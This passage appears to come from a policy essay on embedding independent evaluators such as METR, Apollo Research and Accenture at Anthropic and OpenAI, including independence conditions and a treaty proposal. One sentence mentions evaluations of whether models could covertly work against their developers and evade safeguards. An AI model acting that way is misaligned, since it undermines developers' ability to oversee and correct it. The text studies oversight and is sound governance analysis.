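Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team has six members, who use company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

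OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators a month later. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI decides what access each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

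Independence is a further problem. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter saying that evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the firm's evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business.

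These arrangements are voluntary, but governments could make them binding more easily than they could require companies to meet a level of safety. A treaty could oblige each state to pass a law requiring companies to admit evaluators from an approved list, with fixed terms of access and a right to publish. Outsiders could tell immediately whether a company had admitted the evaluators. Countries that buy AI services or sell chips could penalize noncompliance. The evaluators, like the reviewers in Amano's plan for reactors, would not need the power to give orders.

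A company could carry out all these duties and still release a dangerous model. Evaluators could report what they had examined, but they could not guarantee that the model would behave the same way with millions of users, or that the company had shown them all its models. They would not see stolen or published weights running on someone else's computers. Their work also would not cover a model that a state trained on 1,000 chips in an unmarked building while admitting them to its best-known companies.
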